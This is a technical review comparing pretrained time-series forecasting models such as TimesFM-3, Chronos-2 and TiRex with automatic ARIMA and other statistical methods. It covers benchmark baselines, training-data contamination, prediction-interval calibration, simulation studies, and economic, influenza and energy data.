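ARIMA hardly appears in the developers' tables. Jain and Sen compare TimesFM-3 only with other pretrained forecasters. Meyer, Sole and colleagues write that they leave out the statistical methods because the public leaderboards show them "systematically outperformed". Both benchmarks include automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the seasonal naive forecast among their baselines.

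Critics reply that these baselines are too weak, because developers compare their models with poorly tuned classical methods instead of the combinations that win competitions. Ebrahim and El-Kotory repeat this charge but cite only the M4 organisers' 2020 paper, which appeared before these models existed. Their own results can still be used to test the charge, because GIFT-Eval includes the monthly M4 series. They drew 1,000 of these series, each with at least 120 months of history, and forecast the official test period, the last 18 months.

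| Method | MASE | MASE ÷ seasonal naive | OWA | Outcomes inside the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montero-Manso and co-authors (2nd in M4) | 0.889 | 0.68 | 0.831 | – |
| Smyl's hybrid (1st in M4) | 0.907 | 0.69 | 0.848 | – |
| TiRex | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.855 | 80.1% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.917 | 0.70 | 0.860 | 78.3% |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.929 | 0.71 | 0.862 | 76.1% |
| Average of Theta, smoothing and ARIMA | 0.929 | 0.71 | 0.868 | 78.9% |
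| Automatic ARIMA | 0.939 | 0.72 | 0.891 | 77.9% |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 0.966 | 0.74 | 0.900 | 78.4% |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.00 | 1.161 | 78.0% |

On long monthly series, TimesFM-3's error was 29% below the seasonal naive forecast's, and automatic ARIMA's was 28% below. A simple average of three statistical methods equalled TimesFM-3 on MASE, and the two best entries of 2018 beat every pretrained forecaster. The charge that the seasonal naive forecast is easy to beat is therefore justified for these series, and a combination of methods is much harder to beat. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* found that even repeating the last value beat the seasonal naive forecast in three of the eight categories on GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks.

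The result may not carry over to hourly data. Electricity demand has daily and weekly cycles, but StatsForecast's automatic ARIMA allows only one seasonal period. With a 24-hour season and the default limits, the model's lagged values and differences reach back little more than three days, so it has no term for the same hour a week earlier. Beating it on such data mainly shows that the default settings are unsuitable. An analyst following the Box-Jenkins method would see the weekly pattern in the autocorrelations and add the missing term.

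Software faults can weaken a baseline too. On one group of simulated monthly series, StatsForecast's exponential smoothing had a MASE of 2.41, compared with 1.04 for the same method in R. StatsForecast's optimiser had set the seasonal smoothing coefficient close to zero. Such failures could easily go unnoticed in a benchmark that runs thousands of series automatically.

### Contamination

A pretrained forecaster may have been trained on the test data. An ARIMA model is fitted only to earlier values of the series it forecasts, so this contamination can favour only the pretrained forecaster.

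Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the training and testing of the 22 models. Only 6%, or about 24 datasets, had not been used to train any of them. The 401 include datasets used only for training, which lowers the percentage, although Ebrahim and El-Kotory describe them all as evaluation datasets. Because the figure covers all 22 models together, it does not show how much of any one model's test data was contaminated. The Australian electricity demand series, for example, was training data for Lag-Llama but unseen test data for Chronos and TimesFM.

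Overlaps between training and test data are hard to find because researchers rename, rescale and resample public data. One set of electricity records has at least three names. A solar power dataset has versions with different regions and frequencies, and TiRex and Toto were trained without it as a precaution.

The best-known estimate of how much overlap between training and test data lowers measured error comes from the GIFT-Eval team. They trained new Moirai models on data with no such overlap and compared them with the original Moirai models, whose training data included 0.1% of the test data. On the affected datasets, the original models' average percentage error was lower by 8 points at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long.

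These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The training data of the two groups of models differed in more than the overlap. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues also averaged over just four combinations of dataset and frequency. One poor result accounts for 10 of the 29 points. On the M_DENSE dataset, the clean large model had an error of 169%, compared with 61% for the clean medium-sized model. A model that does so much worse than a smaller version has a problem of its own, so memorised data cannot explain the whole gap.

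Their table also seems to contain a copying error. For all three model sizes, the results for hourly Seattle traffic at medium and long horizons are identical to those for M_DENSE at short and medium horizons. The experiment is good evidence that a small overlap can matter, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Contamination can also be indirect, through other series from the same months, as Castle, Doornik and Hendry had pointed out for M4. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues measured this effect during the stock-market crash of early 2020. They trained small transformers on 484 series that did not include the S&P 500, then forecast that index for 2020. In one version of the training data, the seven stock indices stopped in December 2019, and in the other they continued through 2020. Up to 1 May, the average error was 217 index points with the first version and 190 with the second. Eight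 of ten runs showed this advantage during the crash. Afterwards the two versions were equally accurate.

Rodrigo and Ortiz found that the same kind of overlap cut the error by 43% in an experiment on Madrid's public transport, where nearly all the training series moved with the test series. Nobody has measured the effect in a model trained on millions of mostly unrelated series, where it could be smaller or larger.

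Developers have responded with stricter rules. The GIFT-Eval team published a training collection that excludes its test datasets, and Google used that collection for TimesFM-3. Fev-bench replaces a model's score on a task with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older model, if the developer declares that the task's data were in the training set. This rule depends on honest and complete declarations.

A newer benchmark, TIME, uses 50 datasets chosen to lie outside the public training collections. TimesFM-3 leads there too, with a MASE of 0.640 relative to the seasonal naive forecast, so memorised test data are unlikely to explain most of its success. But its lead in CRPS over the largest Toto 2.0 model shrinks from 4.2% on GIFT-Eval to 0.6% on TIME. Indirect contamination also remains possible, because TIME's series cover 2020 to 2025 and TimesFM-3's training data extend to November 2023. Only simulated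 series, or data recorded after training ended, rule out memorised outcomes.

### Prediction intervals over long horizons

A forecast is well calibrated if outcomes fall below its 90% quantile 90% of the time, and likewise for the other quantiles. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured the average gap between the stated and actual percentages for ARIMA, N-BEATS and five pretrained forecasters on six datasets, including daily sales, blood glucose and monthly patent counts.

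Calibration error grew with the horizon for both the pretrained forecasters and the two older methods. The pretrained forecasters were generally better calibrated than ARIMA. Their error was close to or below 5 percentage points on every dataset except patents, and on three datasets it stayed in that range even 64 steps ahead. ARIMA's intervals were usually too wide.

The ARIMA intervals in this test may be unreliable because of a problem with the fitting or the software. Adler and colleagues also generated series from pure noise and from a first-order autoregression, both of which an ARIMA model describes exactly. With enough data, a correctly fitted ARIMA model should have almost perfect intervals on such series. ARIMA's point forecasts were good, but its intervals were less well calibrated than those of the pretrained models. On the M4 sample, however, ARIMA's 80% intervals contained 77.9%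 of the outcomes, slightly closer to the target than TimesFM-3's 76.1%.

Models that forecast one stretch at a time and feed it back as if it were data can produce intervals that are far too narrow in long forecasts. For a random walk whose monthly changes have a standard deviation of 1, the correct 80% interval 65 months ahead is ±1.28·√65, or ±10.3. If a model forecasts 64 months, adds its median forecast to the history and starts again, it treats month 65 as only one step away. Its 80% interval is then ±1.28, which contains the outcome about 13% of the time.

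Chronos-Bolt and the version of TimesFM that Adler and colleagues tested feed a single forecast path back in as input. Other models feed back several possible paths, which preserves some of the uncertainty, but all the models that used feedback were overconfident over long horizons. TiRex and YingLong, which forecast the whole horizon at once, did not have this problem. Google took the same approach in TimesFM-3, which fills in all the blank patches in a single pass.

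A good average can also hide errors at particular horizons. If a model's 80% intervals contain 90% of the outcomes next month and 70% a year ahead, the average is exactly 80%. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested for this pattern in 14 pretrained forecasters on 55 short-horizon GIFT-Eval datasets. Measuring each step separately raised the average calibration error by 40%. For Chronos-2, the error rose from 6.4 to 9.2 percentage points. Some increase would occur by chance, but the difference was statistically significant for 86% of the model-dataset combinations with enough forecasts to test. The difference also grew with longer horizons.

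Forecasters can correct part of the error by checking the quantiles against earlier outcomes and relabelling them to match. On one traffic dataset, this raised the share of outcomes inside Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. But a single correction shifts every horizon in the same direction, so if the intervals are too wide next month and too narrow a year ahead, the forecaster has to correct each horizon separately.

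## Automatic ARIMA against pretrained forecasters on unseen data, 2026

A pretrained forecaster cannot have memorised a series that did not exist when its developers trained it. In September 2026 Ebrahim and El-Kotory therefore compared TimesFM-3 with automatic ARIMA on thousands of artificial series that they generated from known rules. They later added American economic data for 2025 and 2026.

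### Nine known processes

The two statisticians chose nine processes and generated 200 series from each at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values), for a total of 36 scenarios and 7,200 series. They compared TimesFM-3 with automatic ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing, Theta, the average of these three, and the seasonal naive forecast. Each method forecast the next 12 values. On the two processes with a yearly pattern, the statistical methods were given the length of the season, which TimesFM-3 had to infer from the data.

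Ebrahim and El-Kotory fixed the processes, the scores and five predictions in a protocol that, according to file times on their own computer, they finished 22 minutes before the first forecasts. They did not deposit it with an outside registry, so readers have to take the order of events on trust. But none of the five predictions held up without qualification, which makes it less likely that they wrote the protocol to fit the results.

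The table gives the average MASE of the two main rivals on the shortest and the longest series.

| Process | ARIMA, 24 values | TimesFM-3, 24 values | ARIMA, 200 values | TimesFM-3, 200 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, φ1 = 0.7 | 1.49 | 1.42 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| ARIMA(1,0,1) | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with steady growth | 5.28 | 4.66 | 4.20 | 4.30 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 2.28 | 1.32 | 0.89 | 1.16 |
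| Seasonal exponential smoothing | 1.57 | 1.15 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Sudden jump in level | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Growth that levels off | 1.08 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Intermittent demand | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Autoregression with changing volatility | 1.37 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 1.20 |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error of all the methods in 16 of the 36 scenarios, automatic ARIMA in 10 and the seasonal naive forecast in 4. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than ARIMA in 11 scenarios and significantly worse in 9. The other 16 showed no significant difference, but the two methods may not be equally good there, because 200 series per scenario were enough to detect only differences of about 6% or more. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than the average of the three statistical methods in 27 scenarios and significantly worse in 3.

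On the plain autoregression, both methods were already close to the best possible accuracy. With 200 values, ARIMA had a MASE of 1.27 and TimesFM-3 had 1.25, compared with about 1.23 for a forecaster who knew the process exactly.

Four of TimesFM-3's 11 wins over ARIMA come from intermittent demand, where MASE is misleading. These series resemble sales of a spare part that customers order in three months out of ten, five units at a time on average, so demand averages 1.5 units a month. Forecasting zero every month gives an average absolute error of 1.5, while forecasting the true average gives about 2.1. The zero forecast scores better, but a firm that relied on it would never restock.

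TimesFM-3's median forecasts were close to zero, and forecasting exactly zero gave an even lower MASE at every length. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory instead used the average of TimesFM-3's nine quantiles as the forecast, its squared errors were about the same as ARIMA's. Excluding intermittent demand, the record against ARIMA is 7 wins and 9 losses.

After a sudden jump in level, the methods differed mainly in their prediction intervals. The jump inflates the error variance that a statistical method estimates, so ARIMA's 80% intervals contained almost 99% of the outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide as those of the statistical methods and contained 83% to 89% of them.

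### Two years of a seasonal series

The largest differences between the two methods came from the seasonal ARIMA process. Let w(t) be the change from the same month a year earlier, x(t) − x(t−12). The process is

w(t) = 0.6·w(t−1) + 0.5·w(t−12) − 0.3·w(t−13) + e(t).

The coefficient 0.5 links this year's change to last year's. Two years of data contain only 12 year-on-year changes, and no two of them are a year apart, so they provide almost no information about this coefficient. Four years contain 36 changes and 24 pairs a year apart, enough for a rough estimate.

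| Method | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 200 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.28 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Theta | 4.15 | 1.94 | 2.91 | 4.16 |

With 24 months of data, the ARIMA software selected a model with no seasonal term for all 200 series, even though it was given the season's length, and TimesFM-3's error was 42% lower than ARIMA's. With 48 months, the software selected a seasonal model every time, and from then on ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. ARIMA's error was also close to the best possible score, about 0.84, for a forecaster who knows the process. On the seasonal smoothing process, ARIMA's error was 4% to 12% lower than TimesFM-3's from 48 months onwards.

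The failure at 24 months comes from the automatic selection, not from ARIMA models as a class. The seasonal naive forecast is itself an ARIMA model, (0,0,0)(0,1,0)12, with one seasonal difference and no coefficients to estimate. Its error was less than half that of the model the software chose, and lower than TimesFM-3's. An analyst who knows that monthly sales have a yearly pattern could impose the seasonal difference without relying on a test.

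Automatic exponential smoothing failed in the same way on series from its own family of models. With two years of data, its MASE was 3.03, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast. Ebrahim and El-Kotory repeated these tests with the standard R software and found the same failures, so a fault in one program does not explain them.

ARIMA may have done better on longer series because it was given the season length of 12 months. To check this, Ebrahim and El-Kotory gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an extra input. The model's error rose in seven of the eight seasonal scenarios.

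They could not establish why TimesFM-3 does not make better use of long seasonal series. It may give too much weight to older years. The yearly pattern in this process drifts, so last year's pattern is a better guide than the average. Theta estimates one fixed pattern from the whole history, and its error doubled as the series length increased from 48 to 200 months. The seasonal naive forecast, which uses only the latest year, beat TimesFM-3 at every length.

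### A right model that the data cannot identify

A model of the right form may still forecast badly if the series is too short to identify that form or to estimate the coefficients accurately. To separate these problems, Ebrahim and El-Kotory gave an ARIMA program the true orders and let it estimate only the coefficients. The program then beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 scenarios with ARIMA data.

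On 24 values of the plain autoregression, the MASE was 1.35 for ARIMA with the true orders, 1.42 for TimesFM-3 and 1.49 for automatic ARIMA. Having to choose the orders raised ARIMA's error by 10% on this process, and by up to 14% on the other two non-seasonal ARIMA processes. The 10% increase was larger than TimesFM-3's lead over automatic ARIMA. In the 1980s, the difficulty of choosing orders had also let single exponential smoothing beat the wider ARIMA class that includes it.

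With 24 months of data from the seasonal ARIMA process, or two seasonal cycles, 156 of the 200 fits did not converge even though the orders were known. Ebrahim and El-Kotory drew no conclusion from that scenario.

TimesFM-3's lead on short series fits the suggestion by Dai and colleagues that prior knowledge from pretraining acts like additional observations. That effect alone would shrink the lead as a series grows longer, but would not turn it into a deficit of more than 20%. A deficit that large would also require a bias in the network that more data do not remove, perhaps because the seasonal patterns in its training series drifted less than those in the series being forecast.

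### How badly each method can fail

A firm with thousands of products may care more about avoiding very bad forecasts than about having the best one. For each scenario, Ebrahim and El-Kotory divided every method's error by the lowest error in that scenario. The last column leaves out the two scenarios with only two years of seasonal data.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without two-year seasonal data |
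|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of three statistical methods | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3's error was never more than 31% above that of the best method, while every other method had more than twice the best error in at least one scenario. Averaging the three statistical methods did not prevent large errors, because all three forecast poorly on two years of seasonal data.

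This result is less reliable than the head-to-head record. Ebrahim and El-Kotory defined the worst ratio after writing the protocol, and its value depends on which processes they included. They repeated the simulation with randomly drawn coefficients, and in some versions they also added outliers or more extreme errors. TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to between 1.49 and 1.56, and the best statistical method's was between 2.09 and 2.32.

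When the statistical methods had to test for seasonality instead of being given the season's length, ARIMA's worst ratio fell to 1.58, almost level with TimesFM-3's 1.55. ARIMA forecast no better in its worst scenario, and the ratio fell because the seasonal naive forecast it was compared with got worse. With only two years of data the test could not run, so the naive forecast, no longer given the season's length, repeated the last value, and its error rose from 1.09 to 4.26.

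The result also does not extend to pretrained forecasters in general. The worst ratio was 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. At their worst, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex thus did about as badly as automatic ARIMA, and the two Chronos models did worse.

The simulated series were new, but TimesFM-3 may have been trained on similar ones, because Google had included artificial series in its training data. After allowing for difficulty, TimesFM-3's advantage over ARIMA was 4% to 6% larger on jumps, levelling growth and intermittent demand than on the first five processes in the table. Training on similar series could explain this, but so could ARIMA having the wrong form for those three processes.

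### Forecasts up to four years ahead

TimesFM-3's worst case was no longer smaller at longer horizons. In a later test, Ebrahim and El-Kotory generated the nine processes again and forecast 48 steps ahead, or four years of monthly data. The ratios below leave out the process whose growth levels off, which behaved differently.

| Steps ahead | Worst ratio, TimesFM-3 | Worst ratio, automatic ARIMA |
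|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 1.31 | 2.11 |
| 13–24 | 1.39 | 1.60 |
| 25–48 | 1.80 | 1.41 |

In the median scenario, TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer than ARIMA to the best method at steps 25 to 48, with a ratio of 1.06 compared with 1.09 for ARIMA.

The omitted process produced the worst forecasts. By the end of the 200 values of history, the series had flattened out near 200, and it stayed there. TimesFM-3's average forecast nevertheless fell to 128 by step 48, Chronos-2's to 146 and TimesFM-2.5's to 98. Over the 48 steps, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 8.37, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value. Ebrahim and El-Kotory could not determine what in the networks caused the decline. A user could easily catch this error by comparing the forecast with recent values.

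### Monthly business series

The simulation is little help in choosing a method for a particular real series. Ebrahim and El-Kotory matched each of 1,000 monthly M4 series to the ten simulated series most like it in trend, seasonality and other features. They used these matches to predict how TimesFM-3 would compare with ARIMA on the real series. The correlation between the predicted and actual results was only 0.06.

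On the official M4 test period, TimesFM-3 beat automatic ARIMA by 3% on OWA (0.862 against 0.891) but by 1% on MASE. The four best entries of 2018 beat both. In a test with up to three starting points per series, TimesFM-3 had the lower error on 52.6% of the series, and the difference was not significant. ARIMA's large advantage on long seasonal simulated series did not appear here, perhaps because real series mix trend, season and noise in other proportions. Contamination could also have helped TimesFM-3, since the M4 data have been public for years.

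Part of the pattern from the simulations reappeared when each method received only the most recent months of each series. The next table gives the MASE for these shortened histories.

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Last 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Average of three statistical methods | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
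| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

TimesFM-3's lead over ARIMA was 11% with two years of data and shrank steadily as the history grew. The seasonal naive forecast did worse than ARIMA even with two years, unlike in the simulation, so the simulation's seasonal process exaggerates how much accuracy a typical business forecaster loses by leaving out the season. Four years of data were enough for the average of three statistical methods to match the pretrained forecasters.

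### American economic data for 2025 and 2026

Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested the methods on real outcomes that the models should not have seen. They took 101 series from FRED-MD, a public database of monthly American economic series, gave each method the 240 months up to December 2024, and used it to forecast the 18 months from January 2025 to June 2026.

| Method | Average MASE | Median MASE |
|---|---|---|
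| Automatic ARIMA | 0.540 | 0.411 |
| TiRex | 0.556 | 0.439 |
| Average of three statistical methods | 0.556 | 0.445 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.593 | 0.424 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 0.426 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.896 | 0.664 |

TimesFM-3's average error was 12% higher than ARIMA's, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few very poor forecasts raised TimesFM-3's average, and the median errors differed by only 4%. For example, it predicted that short-term interest rates would continue their 2024 decline much further than they did. Makridakis and Hibon had found in 1997 that ARIMA forecasts also carried recent trends too far.

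The 101 series provide less evidence than 101 independent series would, because they all cover the same 18 months of one economy. A method that misjudges interest rates will miss on several of them at once. Google released TimesFM-3 two months after the test period ended, so the claim that the model had not seen the outcomes depends on Google's description of the training data, which gives November 2023 as the latest date for the real series. Any leak would have favoured TimesFM-3, so a leak cannot explain ARIMA's lower error.

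These results differ from those on public benchmarks. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, reports that three pretrained forecasters each had a lower overall quantile loss on GIFT-Eval than every statistical method listed. Contamination is one possible reason, but the kind of data may matter more. GIFT-Eval consists mainly of series recorded daily or more often, while the economic test used monthly data with 20 years of history, which suit automatic ARIMA well.

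### Influenza

Health agencies forecast influenza a few weeks ahead from weekly case reports, which have a strong but irregular yearly peak. Ebrahim and El-Kotory cite a 2026 study by Chu, Szeto and Chung that compares six pretrained forecasters with seasonal ARIMA on 11 years of surveillance data from Hong Kong. Ebrahim and El-Kotory object that nobody can tell from such comparisons why a model works, because the process behind real data is unknown. A health agency may not need the explanation if the same method keeps giving the most accurate forecasts, but it needs results from more than one city, since 11 years contain few epidemics.

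Results from separate influenza studies are also hard to combine. According to *Influenza-Like Illness Forecasting Using Multisource Data*, a study of cases in Hubei, China, few researchers have systematically compared statistical, machine-learning and deep-learning models. Differences in data, error measures and design make existing comparisons a poor guide to choosing a method. The COVID-19 pandemic also changed how influenza spreads, and it is unclear whether current models can adapt.

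Pretraining may help networks forecast influenza-like illness. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) reports that networks forecast it very effectively one to four weeks ahead, especially after pretraining on large collections such as M4 or on related data such as hospital admissions.

### Energy

The largest of these applied tests, *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026), left out ARIMA and other statistical methods on the grounds that tree-based methods are the usual choice in energy forecasting. It compared pretrained forecasters with boosted trees (XGBoost) and random forests on 54 energy datasets, including national electricity demand, household use, wind and solar output, and prices. Most of the data came at 15-minute intervals. The researchers forecast one, two and three days ahead from 35 starting points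 in each dataset.

The score is the root mean squared error divided by the average size of the values, and the table gives its median over all tests.

| Method | Past values only | With weather and calendar data |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.573 | 0.472 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.586 | 0.474 |
| XGBoost | – | 0.611 |
| Random forest | – | 0.696 |

Chronos-2's median error was 23% lower than XGBoost's, although the researchers had trained and tuned XGBoost on the full history of each dataset. When Chronos-2 used only past values and XGBoost still used weather and calendar data, Chronos-2's error was only 6% lower. The extra inputs helped Chronos-2 most on weather-dependent generation, chiefly wind and solar power, where they cut its error from 0.562 to 0.347.

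Further training improved Chronos-2 on some datasets and made it much worse on others. When Obermeier and colleagues fitted it to each dataset, it had the lowest error more often than any other method, but its median error rose to 0.599.

The energy results cannot replace a comparison with ARIMA, and they lack the simulation's safeguards. Obermeier and colleagues chose openly available datasets, so the models may have been trained on some of the data. Their finding also conflicts with an earlier one they cite. Hornek and co-authors tested pretrained forecasters on electricity prices in five European markets, without weather or calendar inputs, and methods fitted to the task consistently beat the pretrained models. On the price series in the FETS benchmark, Chronos-2 beat XGBoost even without those inputs (0.331 against 0.462, where lower is better), so the missing inputs cannot fully explain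 the conflict. The choice of models, markets or rival methods must account for the rest.
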